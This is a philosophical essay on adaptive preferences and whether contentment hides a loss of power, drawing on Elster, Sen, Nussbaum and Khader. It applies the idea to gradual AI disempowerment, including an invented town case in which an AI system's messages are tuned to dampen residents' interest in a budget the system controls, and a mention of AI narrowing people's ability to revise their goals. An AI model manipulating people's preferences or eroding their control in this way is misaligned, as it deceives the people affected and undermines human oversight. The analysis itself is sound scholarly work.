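# Adaptive preferences and contentment as a mask for disempowerment

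## Why satisfaction can be a poor sign of power

An adaptive preference is one that a person has because their options were limited. The standard example is Aesop's fable *The Fox and The Grapes*. A fox jumps repeatedly for ripening grapes on a high branch but can't reach them, so he gives up and walks away, sure that they are sour.

An hour after giving up on the grapes, the fox would seem content, and nothing in his manner would show that he had badly wanted them or that they were out of reach. People can also stop wanting work, schooling, money or political influence that they cannot get, which makes their satisfaction hard to interpret. Jon Elster gave this its usual name, "adaptive preference formation", in the chapter *Sour grapes* (2016; first published in 1983), and the economist Amartya Sen raised a related worry about people who come to accept deprivation. In *Gradual Disempowerment*,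 Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry about AI, arguing that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps while appearing to prosper.

### Preferences, contentment and power

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) calls it a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and always compares two things. Preferences can show in what people choose, what they report, or both.

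The difference between choices and reports matters once options disappear, because a choice shows only how someone ranks the available options. Suppose the fox can have grapes, berries or nothing, and the grapes then grow out of reach. He takes the berries, as he would whether he had always liked them best or still preferred grapes. An observer who sees only this later choice can't tell which is true. The observer would have to ask him, and his answer would depend on what he wants by then.

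Contentment is a person's favourable judgment of, or feeling about, their own situation. A person's option set consists of the outcomes they could bring about if they chose. Disempowerment is the loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, whether or not the person minds. This is close to losing what Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, calls power-to, the capacity to take a broad range of actions. Power-over, by contrast, is the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not.

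Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, use the similar term "situational disempowerment" in a different sense. It means that in a given situation a person has false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not authentically theirs, or acts against their own values. They imagine someone who cares about a forest, has no time, and asks an AI system to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the draft misstates the person's position, the person is situationally disempowered, even though they could have written their own comment. Conversely, a prisoner who sees their circumstances clearly and acts on their own values is empowered in this sense, despite having hardly any options.

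### Why satisfaction is normally good evidence

People with power generally use it to get what they want, and people who lose it generally complain. As long as both are true, a satisfaction survey is a cheap and fairly good way to tell who has power and who has lost it.

*The Good Life of the Powerful*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, found evidence that experiencing power raises well-being. It drew on experiments and on four surveys, which covered life in general, work, romantic relationships and friendship. The proposed explanation is that power lets people act in line with their inner states, which makes them feel more authentic. Well-being also rose with authenticity when a further experiment manipulated authenticity directly. But these studies attribute the increase in well-being to the experience of power, and a person can feel powerful while having few options.

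Swiss cantons differ in how much they let citizens decide by direct vote, so researchers can test how real political rights relate to well-being. Frey, Kucher and Stutzer, in *Outcome, Process & Power in Direct Democracy*, reported much higher well-being where these rights were stronger. That could be because direct democracy produces better roads and schools. To separate the two explanations, Frey and Stutzer (2004), in *Beyond Outcomes*, used more than 6,000 interviews to compare citizens with foreigners living in the same region. Both groups get the same roads and schools, but only citizens can vote, so any extra gain in well-being that citizens enjoy in regions with stronger rights should come from the rights themselves. They found such a gain, but none from actually taking part. They suggest that people may value a right that they rarely or never use.

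This result has not held up well. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2012), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, analysed all 26 cantons and found no substantive positive effect of direct democracy on happiness. They also separated satisfaction with life from satisfaction with how democracy works, which earlier work had conflated, and found very little sign that the two rise and fall together. Direct democracy did show some effect on satisfaction with democracy, but this came from using the rights rather than having them, roughly the opposite of Frey and Stutzer's finding. In an interview with Swissinfo, Stadelmann-Steffen described the happiness findings as not really robust.

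If the later analysis is right, general life satisfaction is a crude measure of power. A whole population could lose its vote and report the same life satisfaction, without anyone's wants having changed, because the question is too broad to detect the loss. An unchanged score therefore wouldn't be evidence that people had adapted, either. A question about how the town or country is run would be more relevant.

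The assumption that people who lose power complain also has exceptions. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) describes an experiment in which one group wrote about a time when they felt powerless, while researchers prompted another group to feel powerful. Both groups then read statistics about inequality in the United States, such as that the richest 1% own as much as the bottom 90%. The low-power group was more willing to rationalise the inequality. Robb Willer suggests that people who cannot change their circumstances may feel that rationalising is all they can do. Writing about powerlessness for a few minutes is very different from losing a job or a vote, so the experiment is weak evidence about real losses of power, but it does give a reason not to interpret silence as approval.

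### The masking claim

Both halves of the ordinary inference assume that people's wants hold still while their power changes. The masking claim is what follows if they do not. It says that people can lose power while their satisfaction stays high, because their wants have changed with their situation. In steps:

1. A person's options shrink.
2. Their wants shrink too, so that they stop wanting much of what they can no longer get.
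3. Their reports and choices track whether the remaining wants are met.
4. Their reports therefore stay favourable, and their choices show no frustration.

Adaptation can hide a loss of power completely. For example, someone might want ten things and be able to get eight. They then lose access to four of the eight, and in time come to want only five things, including the four they can still get. They can still get 80% of what they want, as they could before the loss. If satisfaction depends on that proportion, a survey will find no change. If their wants had shrunk only to eight, they could get just half of what they wanted, and the survey would show the loss. How well satisfaction masks a loss therefore depends on how far people adapt, which has to be established with evidence and doesn't follow from the four steps alone.

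The claim also requires the second step to happen *because* of the first, or at least along with it. Satisfaction can survive a loss of power simply because something else makes up for it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people keep their wealth, for example through government transfers, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions, and they write that prosperity could mask the shift. Nobody's wants have to change in this case, because people still get enough of what they always wanted, and influence was a small part of that.

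One way to keep changing wants from hiding a loss is to fix the yardstick in advance. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a formal model of a person who takes advice from an AI system, does this with the index

$$Dis_t = V^{alone}_{u_0}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}[V^{beh}_t].$$

Here $u_0$ stands for the goals the person had at the start. The first term is how well the person could have met those goals acting alone from the starting position $x_0$. The second is how well their actual course of action, under the system's influence, can be expected to meet the same goals. The index is positive when the person ends up worse off, by their original goals, than they would have been with no adviser. Adopting more modest goals later does not lower the index, because $u_0$ stays fixed. The person with the ten wants, for example, has fallen from eight out of ten to four out of ten on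 the original list, whatever satisfaction they now report.

The model covers the case in which a person's goals stay the same while their ability to achieve them declines. It leaves for future work the case in which the relationship with the AI system changes the goals. The masking claim requires the person's goals to change while their ability declines. Measuring power against a fixed set of goals also has a problem, because people sometimes revise their goals for good reasons. For example, an adult who no longer wants to be an astronaut does not suffer a loss by not going to space.

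### Two separate questions

"Are contented people really disempowered?" combines an evidential question, whether their contentment hides a loss of power, with a moral one, whether a loss that nobody minds is still a harm. Answering one leaves the other open. Someone could accept that contentment very often hides losses of power but think that no harm comes of it, or could consider a publicly recorded loss a serious wrong even though everyone is happy with it. Bales separates the two questions by analysing what human disempowerment would be while mostly setting aside whether it would be bad. Disempowerment need not be bad, since a cruel dictator who loses control of a society is also disempowered.

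Economists face a version of the evidential question when they judge a policy by what people prefer. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, grant that getting what one prefers is not the same as being well off. They defend the practice because they think preferences reliably indicate what is good for people, provided that people care about their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Sarch (2015) replies that somebody still has to show that preferences are reliable enough for this purpose. Even if somebody did, satisfaction could be excellent evidence that a person is doing well without being good evidence that they have any power over their situation, as with a child in a good home.

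Elster's moral objection is to the utilitarian who judges a society by how far it satisfies individual wants. For this utilitarian, Elster writes, the fox loses no welfare by being kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour anyway. But the fox thinks so because he is sure he cannot have them, and it is hard to justify an allocation by a preference that the allocation caused. The preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* gives two objections. First, if preferences could adapt without limit, any policy would satisfy them, and the theory would give no guidance. Second, the fox would intuitively have been better off with the grapes.

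That intuition is harder to apply to power than to fruit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three views of welfare, which identify it with material conditions, with the satisfaction of a person's wishes, or with a mental state such as happiness. A contented person who has lost only influence is still happy, their present wishes are met, and their food, housing and health care are as good as before. On the simple form of each view, the loss has not reduced their welfare, so anyone who thinks it is a harm in itself needs a further reason. That reason may lie in how the person's preference came about. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contrasts satisfying an induced preference with the flourishing that goes with an informed commitment, one that the person endorses on reflection and remains able to revise. The contrast is plausible, but since every preference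 has causes, it remains unclear what makes one "induced" in the bad sense.

### An invented case: the town budget

In an invented town, residents used to decide the budget at open meetings, which 30% of them attended. An AI system now decides the budget. The meetings still take place, and 2% of residents attend. In a yearly survey, residents' average satisfaction with the way the town is run was 8 out of 10 before the change and is the same now.

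Three different histories fit these figures.

- **(a)** Residents kept attending for a while after the change. Whatever they said, the system's budget came out the same. Once attending changed nothing, they lost interest in the budget.
- **(b)** The system also writes the town's messages to residents about the budget, and its operators tuned those messages to lower residents' interest, because fewer objections meant fewer delays. The tuning worked.
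- **(c)** Residents tried both arrangements for several years. They kept the power to switch back by a simple vote, they know that they have it, and they prefer the free time.

In (a) and (b) the residents have lost the ability to decide the budget and cannot get it back, so they are disempowered. In (c) they can still make their own budget but have delegated the work. Sharma and colleagues note, about their own narrower concept, that deference is not disempowerment in itself and that adults sometimes hand over authority willingly. Attendance falls by the same amount in all three histories, so it does not distinguish them, and low use of a right does not show that people have lost it or stopped valuing it.

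In history (a), the residents lost their options first and then their interest, as the masking claim describes, so their indifference is an adaptive preference. In history (b), it is a manufactured preference, meaning that another agent or an optimising system produced it because it serves that agent's or system's objective. In this case, people can lose interest before they lose power. The messages could have gone out while the meetings still decided everything, and the residents would then have put up little resistance to the handover. Bales notes that shaping what people want and believe to suit one's own interests is itself a way of exercising power.

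The residents in (c) seem to have the best claim that nothing bad has happened to them, but that claim holds only while voting to switch back remains a real option. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* raises the possibility that an AI system faithfully pursues a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing their ability to revise it. After twenty years, perhaps nobody in the town knows how to draw up a budget, and (c) has started to turn into (a) even though the survey results have not changed.

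## Sour grapes: preferences that adjust to what is possible

In the town budget case, residents who gave up because nobody listened and residents who gladly delegated the work give the same answers in the yearly survey. Elster writes at the end of *Sour grapes* that "ethics needs history". He thinks survey answers like these can't settle whether an arrangement is good, because it also matters how people came to want what they want.

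### The argument against utilitarianism

Elster's objection to utilitarianism, which the fox illustrates, runs roughly as follows:

1. Utilitarians take people's wants as given and rank the possible arrangements by how well each one satisfies them.
2. People tend to adjust their wants to what they can get.
3. The options people already have therefore help to determine which arrangement comes out on top.
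4. A ranking that the existing options helped to produce cannot justify keeping people to those options.

Elster thinks every variety of utilitarianism has this problem. He suspects John Rawls's theory of justice has it too, because it needs preferences to compare different bundles of basic goods, even though it distributes those goods rather than satisfaction.

A utilitarian could reply that we can handle changing wants by estimating how satisfied people would be under each arrangement, given the wants they would have there, and choosing the arrangement with the highest total. Elster answers with the example of the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He supposes that industrialisation raised incomes but raised wants even faster, so people ended up richer and more frustrated. The numbers below are invented to fit his assumptions.

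| Total satisfaction, judged by | Pre-industrial society | Industrial society | Richer industrial society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial wants | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Industrial wants | 2 | 6 | 7 |

Before industrialisation, people think they live in the best of the three societies. Afterwards, they would hate to go back and wish they lived in the richer version. A utilitarian who uses only people's rankings can't decide between the old society and the new one, because people prefer whichever of the two they live in. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to conclude that industrialisation was a mistake, because people's satisfaction fell from 8 to 6.

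Elster finds this unacceptable. He describes the new, more ambitious wants as a release from adaptive preferences, and he thinks a large gain in autonomy, meaning here that people's wants are their own, can sometimes justify a small loss of welfare. If welfare always came first, tranquillisers would be a good way to solve social problems.

He admits that the argument has a gap, because the frustration might come from unrealistic hopes rather than from wanting more. *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study of US servicemen that Elster discusses, found more frustration about promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were better. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that frequent promotions had given people excessive hopes. Elster suggests another explanation, that once promotion is common enough, people stop suppressing their wish for it. A utilitarian might reasonably ignore frustration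 that rests on a false belief, but not frustration that comes from wanting more. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because people who badly want something tend to overestimate their chances of getting it. On either explanation, a contented group may simply have too little chance of anything better to hope for it.

The argument also assumes that autonomy matters apart from satisfaction. Someone who rejects that assumption can simply accept that people were better off before industrialisation. And Elster objects to wants that are not people's own, which is a different complaint from objecting to the loss of options.

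### A process behind the person's back

Elster uses the term "adaptive preference formation" for only one of the ways that limited options can change what people want. Wanting many things that are out of reach is hard to live with, and people often relieve the tension by coming to value those things less. They do not choose to do this or notice it happening. Elster compares the process to a drive and links it to what the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes.

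Several other processes have similar results. Someone who misses a promotion, for example, might say that their superiors fear their ability. Elster classes this changed belief about the situation as wishful thinking or rationalisation. If they decide instead that the top job isn't worth having, that is an adaptive preference. Or they might notice their frustration and set about enjoying the free time a less prestigious job leaves them. Elster calls this deliberate reshaping of one's desires "character planning" and associates it with the Stoics, the Buddhists and Spinoza.

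The philosopher Richard Holton points out in a preface to *Sour grapes* that the fox is a slightly awkward example of an adaptive preference. The fox falsely believes that the grapes are sour, but he could have stopped wanting them without being wrong about how they taste.

The contrast with character planning matters most for the argument, because Elster thinks character planning can make people better off without any loss of autonomy. A man in a less than perfect marriage could dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him, or he could cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Adaptation usually means thinking less of what is out of reach, while character planning aims to make people think more of what is available. Adaptation also tends to overshoot, leaving people wanting even less than they could have. But these are only tendencies, and Elster thinks that in general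 the only way to tell the processes apart is to look at how the desire formed. He also came to doubt how far people can choose their own character, and his preface to the book corrects what he considers an overly enthusiastic use of the idea in his earlier work.

People can also change their preferences by learning from experience. Elster's example is a farm labourer who earns less than a factory worker but does not want to move to the city. Suppose he moves anyway and comes to prefer it. If he has learned what city life is like, he now knows both ways of life, and Elster thinks his new preference should count for more than the old one. If he has merely got used to the city, the new preference deserves no extra weight, since he would get used to the countryside again just as easily. People who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would choose better between town and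 country, but Elster thinks they would have less character, so he doesn't conclude that everyone should try everything.

In precommitment, people limit their options to serve a preference they already have, whereas in adaptation the limits shape the preference. Some couples who want to stay together marry partly so that neither can leave on a whim. Over the years, though, they may come to want to stay because they can't easily separate. Elster notes that some people refuse to marry because they want to be sure that their love has not adapted in this way.

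The last contrast is with manipulation by other people. The political theorist Steven Lukes asked whether the supreme exercise of power is to give people the desires you want them to have, for instance through the mass media or control of information. Elster grants that contented subjects are convenient for their rulers, but he doesn't think this explains their contentment. He thinks people adapt because they themselves find frustration intolerable. He also follows the historian Paul Veyne in doubting that rulers can produce such desires on purpose, although he condemns any attempt to do so. History (b) of the town case, in which operators tune the town's messages until residents lose interest in the budget, however, assumes that deliberate manipulation can work.

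### When the options come back

We can test whether the fox's preference is adaptive by lowering the branch. If he eats the grapes with pleasure, he presumably disliked them only because he couldn't reach them. Elster uses a similar test to distinguish adaptation from learning. A labourer who has learned that he likes the city should still prefer it after he returns to the farm, while one who has adapted should come to prefer the farm again.

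Elster himself gives reasons not to rely too heavily on this test. An addict's preference may also persist when their situation changes back, even though addiction isn't learning. A learned preference can fade, perhaps because the person forgets what the experience was like. The test also doesn't distinguish adaptation from character planning, since someone who deliberately stopped wanting a house by the sea may well want one again after an inheritance.

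Breakey's explanation of why adaptive preferences can reverse so quickly, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, raises a further difficulty. In his view, many of Elster's examples involve people who never stopped wanting the thing. They have made a habit of scorning it and dwelling on its defects, and when it becomes available they drop the scorn and admit that they wanted it all along. If he is right, the test detects people who still have the old desire. It is much less likely to detect someone whose desire has really gone, which is the case where satisfaction would hide a loss best. Nobody can run the test if the loss is permanent.

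Elster tentatively suggests another condition, which needs no account of how the desire formed. When the grapes go out of reach, the fox has no reason to change his mind about raspberries and strawberries. More generally, let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the option sets before and after a change, and let $xP_1y$ mean that the person strictly prefers $x$ to $y$ when the option set is $S_1$. Then for autonomous preferences there should be no pair of options with

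$$xP_1y \quad \text{and} \quad yP_2x.$$

A preference may fade into indifference or develop from it, but a strict preference should not reverse. In Elster's example, a free civilian would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once imprisoned there, he might prefer being a guard to being a free civilian, and rank being a prisoner last. This violates the condition against reversal twice, because he now prefers being a guard to both other options. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment and still ranked being a guard below both, Elster would see truly Stoic self-mastery.

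The condition can also give false alarms. People sometimes learn something important just as their options change, and a reversed preference may reflect what they learned. To rule that out, an observer would again need to know how the preference formed.

### What is wrong with adapting

Elster complains that adaptive preferences are not autonomous, but he admits that he can't define autonomy. In the book he treats it as whatever remains after removing the desires that irrational processes have produced. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular, because Elster needs the idea of autonomy to explain why adaptation is bad, but has to know that adaptation is bad before he can say what autonomy is.

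Colburn also finds three different ways of separating adaptation from character planning in Elster's work, and rejects all of them:

- Elster calls adaptation a purely causal process. But deliberate planning has causes too.
- He says that adaptation is unconscious. But people rarely decide to become hungry or sleepy, and there is nothing wrong with those desires.
- He says that drives shape adaptive preferences, while desires about one's own desires guide character planning. Colburn replies with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman has learned to want to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she wants to be free of such disobedient desires. Her wish to be obedient is a desire about her desires, yet it may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little.

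Colburn himself defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. He argues that covert influence undermines it. An influence is covert if it can explain what a person wants only while it stays hidden from them. In an example he borrows from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience leave wanting ice cream. If they find out about the frames, they may still want some, but either they now have reasons of their own or they regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. The frames alone no longer explain a sincere preference. Similarly, the fox can't go on rejecting the grapes as sour once he realises that he thinks so only because he can't reach them. A character planner knows what they are doing and why, so no such influence is hidden from them.

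This improves on Elster because it explains why unnoticed hunger is harmless but unnoticed sour grapes are not. It also suggests a practical question: would the person keep the preference if they learned where it came from? The answer would not be conclusive, because people are good at finding new reasons for what they already want. They might keep a preference they would never have formed with more options.

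Others locate the fault in the person's reasoning. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes does not. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) gives the example of a car buyer with a long commute who cares more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior, but finds that the efficient car is unavailable. Buying the elegant car makes sense, but deciding that fuel efficiency matters less than elegance does not, because the commute is as long as ever. The unavailability of an option can be a good reason to choose something else, but it is the wrong kind of reason to change one's standards.

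The mistake in the car example is easy to see partly because we know the buyer's old standards. After several years, the buyer might have revised those standards so thoroughly that nothing looks out of place. Colburn cites a similar worry from David Zimmerman, who complains that Bovens pays too much attention to the content of preferences and so misses some important kinds of adaptation.

### When adapting is reasonable

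People adapt all the time and are often right to, although adaptation has so far looked like a defect. The philosopher Donald Bruckner, whose defence of adaptive preferences Breakey draws on, thinks Elster asks the wrong question about them. Bruckner's test is whether a person would endorse the preference if they examined it, even if they did not acquire it autonomously. They need not actually examine it.

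Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult, she loves the game for the exercise, the competition and her own skill. Taking tennis away from her would still harm her, which shows that a preference can have value even if it was formed in a bad way.

However, Amy's endorsement is weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong, because she reflects with the values she has now. Somebody who has adapted thoroughly will tend to approve of the result. Breakey allows that misinformed adaptation may fail the test, and cites the Stoic philosopher Epictetus on girls who learn from men's flattery that their only prospects lie in pleasing men. They might reject this preference if they knew what other chances of happiness they had. It is hard to say how much they would have to know. If brief introspection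 is enough, almost any preference passes, but nobody can have full knowledge of every life they might have led.

Breakey's own defence draws on the Stoics and Epicureans, who thought that happiness depends closely on having desires one can fulfil. Someone who sees little chance of getting what they want, and who would be happier without wanting it, has good reason to give up the desire. Breakey calls this Hellenistic adaptation. It spares people disappointment, the anxiety of depending on luck, the discomfort of craving, and conflicts with desires they could satisfy. It does not require a Stoic's lifelong discipline and can be largely unconscious, although the person must be aware at some level that they are failing to get what they want. Breakey thinks that someone who burns old photographs after a break-up, or tells themselves to make the best of things, is already shaping their own ends.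 He therefore finds Elster's line between blind adaptation and deliberate planning too sharp.

He also argues that adaptation can protect people from the power of others. As Epictetus taught, whoever can grant or withhold what you want is your master, so a person who wants nothing from a tyrant has escaped one kind of control. But the tyrant can still decide what happens to them. They have become less vulnerable to pressure without regaining any ability to influence outcomes.

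Breakey distinguishes Hellenistic adaptation from resignation. Resigned people are not happy. They still have their desires but have learned that nothing they do makes a difference, or that their happiness does not count. He suggests that people resign themselves to widespread powerlessness because they can't adapt to it, and that some control over one's life may therefore be a need rather than just a want. If so, satisfaction could hide a loss of influence over one area of life better than a loss of control over nearly everything. This is a conjecture that only evidence about real losses can settle.

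Other people have only limited reason to defer to an adapted preference, even a perfectly reasonable one. A person can be wise to stop wanting something that is still worth wanting. Breakey concludes that people's adapted preferences should count when they consent to something that happens to them, but are poor grounds for distributing opportunities to others.

### The town budget again

In history (a), the residents lost interest in the budget after they lost their say over it. If they didn't notice why, they have adaptive preferences in Elster's narrow sense, and he would not accept their 8 out of 10 as a justification for the new system. But some residents might openly explain that they stopped caring because caring made no difference, and that they are happier with their evenings free. That is closer to character planning or Hellenistic adaptation. Colburn would find no covert influence,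 and they would probably pass Bruckner's test too. They still can't change the budget, so a preference can be autonomous, and even sensible, in someone who is disempowered.

The town could try Elster's test by giving the meetings back their power for a year. If attendance rose from 2% to its old level of 30%, that alone would not prove adaptation, because some people may have cared all along and stayed away because going was pointless. The town could therefore ask residents beforehand whether the budget interests them. Those who said no and then attended regularly would be the most likely cases of adaptation. If attendance stayed at 2%, residents might prefer their free time, or they might have adapted too deeply for one year to undo.

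History (c) is easier for Elster. The residents have tried both arrangements, so they know what each is like, and they can still switch back. He argues that if someone wants to do something and knows they are free to do it or not, necessity cannot have produced the want. Some other disreputable influence might have produced it, but the residents' preference for delegating is not adaptive, and their satisfaction reasonably counts in the arrangement's favour.

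Children who later grow up in the town will not have tried both arrangements. Their parents' experience may be a good guide for them, but on Breakey's view it would not justify taking away their right to vote the system out.

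## Contentment with deprivation: Sen, Nussbaum, Khader and their critics

Elster asks how a preference came about, whereas many writers on poverty ask what a person has come to accept. A woman might be content with too little food because she has suppressed her wish for more, because she never knew she could have more, or because she has decided, after thinking about it, that her sons should eat first. Elster would treat these as different cases. Sen and the philosophers who took up his work think her hunger in all three is reason enough to be careful with her contentment.

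### The widows of Singur

In 1944, the year after a famine that killed more than two million people in Bengal, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed the health of people in Singur, a rural area near Calcutta. *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal 1949) published the results. Sen made them well known in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) by comparing the answers of widows and widowers. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen then left out the people who called themselves ill, since illness has fairly clear medical criteria, and found that 45.6% of widowers and no widows called their health indifferent.

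Widows in rural India were a particularly deprived group, so they probably weren't really so much healthier than the widowers. Sen argues that the widows had learned to accept poor health as normal and no longer saw it as something to complain about.

The survey answers alone don't establish this. A widow may have felt ill but not wanted to tell an official. She may also have had little to compare her health with. Sen later used the term "positional objectivity" for beliefs that are reasonable from where a person stands, such as the belief that constant stomach pain is normal in a village where everyone has it. Someone who believes this lacks information, but her wants may not have shrunk. Rating one's own health also isn't expressing a preference, because it doesn't rank options. The example is better evidence that people's reports can miss a severe deprivation than that their wants adjust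 to it.

Later Indian surveys support that more modest conclusion. As *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes, wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although death rates and life expectancy indicate that poorer Indians are less healthy. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports with their own diagnostic test results and found that the reports greatly understated hypertension and lung disease. But hypertension often has no symptoms, so people can fail to report it without having adapted to anything.

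Later data show a different gap between widows and widowers. *Morbidity Patterns and Health Care Seeking Behavior among Older Widows in India* (Agrawal and Keshri, 2014) used a 2004 national survey and found 13% more illness among older widows than among older widowers. The two surveys covered different people and asked different questions, so the later one doesn't refute Sen's reading of the earlier one, but it does suggest that if the widows of Singur had learned not to complain, this was particular to their time and place.

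### Why Sen rejects happiness as the measure

Sen sets out the general argument in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987). Deprived people may be used to inequality, unaware that society could change, resigned to fate, or convinced that the existing order is legitimate. It then makes sense for them to enjoy small mercies and want only what seems feasible, since this saves them from constant disappointment. Their deprivation hardly shows up in measures of happiness or desire fulfilment, but they are still underfed or overworked, so Sen concludes that these measures are flawed.

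The argument is meant to apply even when people adapt consciously and rationally. Sen, like Breakey, allows that adapting can be quite sensible. The argument combines an evidential claim, that contentment can hide deprivation, with a moral claim, that the deprivation is bad for the person even if they don't mind it. A utilitarian could accept the evidential claim but deny the moral one, and say that a happy person who eats little is doing well as long as the happiness is real and lasts.

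Sen proposes judging how well people are doing by their functionings and capabilities. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished. A capability is a real freedom to do or be something of value. Sen's examples include being able to avoid preventable illness, to read and write, to take part in the life of the community, and to appear in public without shame. The distinction matters when two people do the same thing but have different options. In Sen's example, a person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but only the person fasting could have eaten. Happiness still counts in this approach, because being able to be happy is a valuable capability, but it is no longer the measure of all the others.

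Measuring capabilities comes closer to measuring power than a satisfaction survey does, because a capability concerns what people could do if they chose. Researchers still have to decide which capabilities matter and how much, and Sen grants that combining them into a single index is difficult.

Some anthropologists doubted that the idea of personal welfare made sense everywhere. They had observed that a typical rural Indian woman, if asked about her own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or would answer it by describing how her family was doing. Sen accepts the observation but gives several reasons not to drop the idea:

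- Women's perceptions of themselves vary within India and can change quickly with politics or paid work.
- A woman who thinks only of her family's welfare is less likely to challenge an unequal division of food or medicine, so her attitude helps to keep the inequality going. Sen writes that inequalities often survive by "making allies out of the deprived".
- Illness and hunger are bad for people whether or not they have a concept of personal welfare.

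In the 1980s there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America but only 97 in developing countries. Sen calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched the African average. He worked from population counts, and could not have found this shortfall by surveying how satisfied people were.

### How modest wants can make a deprivation worse

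Sen also argues that people whose idea of their own interest takes little account of their well-being tend to get a worse deal when a household divides the gains from living together. Economists often model this division as a bargaining problem. For two people, the mathematician John Nash proposed the division that maximises the product of their gains, measured against what each would have if cooperation broke down. Sen objects that such models assume people see their own interests clearly.

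An invented example shows how this could work. A couple has 12 units of food to divide, and neither would have any without the other. If each of them counts only their own food, Nash's rule gives them 6 units each. Now suppose that the wife counts every unit her husband eats as worth a quarter of a unit to her, while he still counts only his own. If he gets $y$ units, the rule maximises

$$\left[(12-y)+\tfrac{1}{4}y\right]y,$$

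which is largest when $y=8$. The wife now eats 4 units instead of 6. But when she reckons up her interests, she gets $4+\tfrac{1}{4}\times 8=6$, exactly the score she had before. A survey that asked how well the household served her interests would find no change, although she has lost a third of her food.

If her husband cared about her meals as much as she cares about his, the rule would again give them 6 units each. The wife loses out in this example because only one of them cares in this way, not because caring about one's family is itself a problem.

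Sen adds that these disadvantages can reinforce themselves. The person who does better in one round may get more education or a better job, which strengthens their position in the next. Paid work can help to reverse the process. Sen cites Zarina Bhatty's study of women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad, most of whom said that their families treated them better because of what they earned. By contrast, Maria Mies found that lace makers in Narsapur benefited little, although their lace sold on the world market. They worked at home, and they themselves regarded the work as a spare-time supplement to their husbands' work. The comparison suggests that recognition of women's contributions matters, as well as the contributions themselves. But the women in Allahabad also earned more, so the comparison can't separate the effect of changed perceptions from the effect of the money.

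### Nussbaum's list

Unlike Sen, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum settled on a definitive list of capabilities, and she uses adaptation to argue that we need one. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they apparently felt no anger about it and did not regard their conditions as unhealthy. Afterwards they began to demand clean water and better services.

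If governments should simply satisfy the preferences people have, nothing in the women's situation called for action until the programme made them dissatisfied. In fact, the programme would then have made things worse, because it created a demand that nobody had yet met. Nussbaum finds this absurd. She concludes that policy needs a standard that doesn't depend on what people currently want, and proposes ten central capabilities that every citizen should have up to some threshold:

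- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- the use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation with other people
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum acknowledges that her list of capabilities includes many things that women over the ages have not wanted for themselves. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a LibreTexts chapter by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, explains that Nussbaum regards people who do not want an item on the list as having adaptive preferences, deformed by injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit.

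The dirty water example is good support for the claim that existing preferences aren't enough. It supports Nussbaum's list much less, since many other standards would also count dirty water as bad. Nussbaum appeals to the idea of a life worthy of human dignity, and hopes that people with very different religions and philosophies can agree on the list for political purposes. She also gives some weight to what people want once they are well informed. But these informed desires support the list independently only if someone's rejection of an item after careful thought can count against that item, rather than being treated as a sign of deformed preferences.

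The last item bears directly on disempowerment because it includes being able to take part effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. A person who is well fed, healthy and happy but has no political influence lacks a central capability, even if they don't care about it. Nussbaum can therefore answer the moral question about contented people who lose power by saying that they have lost something justice requires them to have. Someone who doubts that the item belongs on the list, however, has no reason to change their mind just because these people are contented.

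### Khader's definition

Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about development work with women, wanted a definition that would help practitioners decide when to be concerned. The definition in her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, which LibreTexts quotes, has three conditions. A preference is adaptive if:

1. it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing;
2. the person formed it under conditions that were not conducive to their basic flourishing; and
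3. we do not think they would have formed it under conditions that were.

A woman may eat less than she needs because she believes that women deserve less food than men. Her preference meets all three conditions: it harms her, she formed it in a community that feeds women last, and she would probably not have formed it elsewhere. A rich man who ruins his health with drink may meet the first condition but not the second. A nun who fasts until she is weak might fail the third, if she would have taken up the same religious life had she come from a comfortable home.

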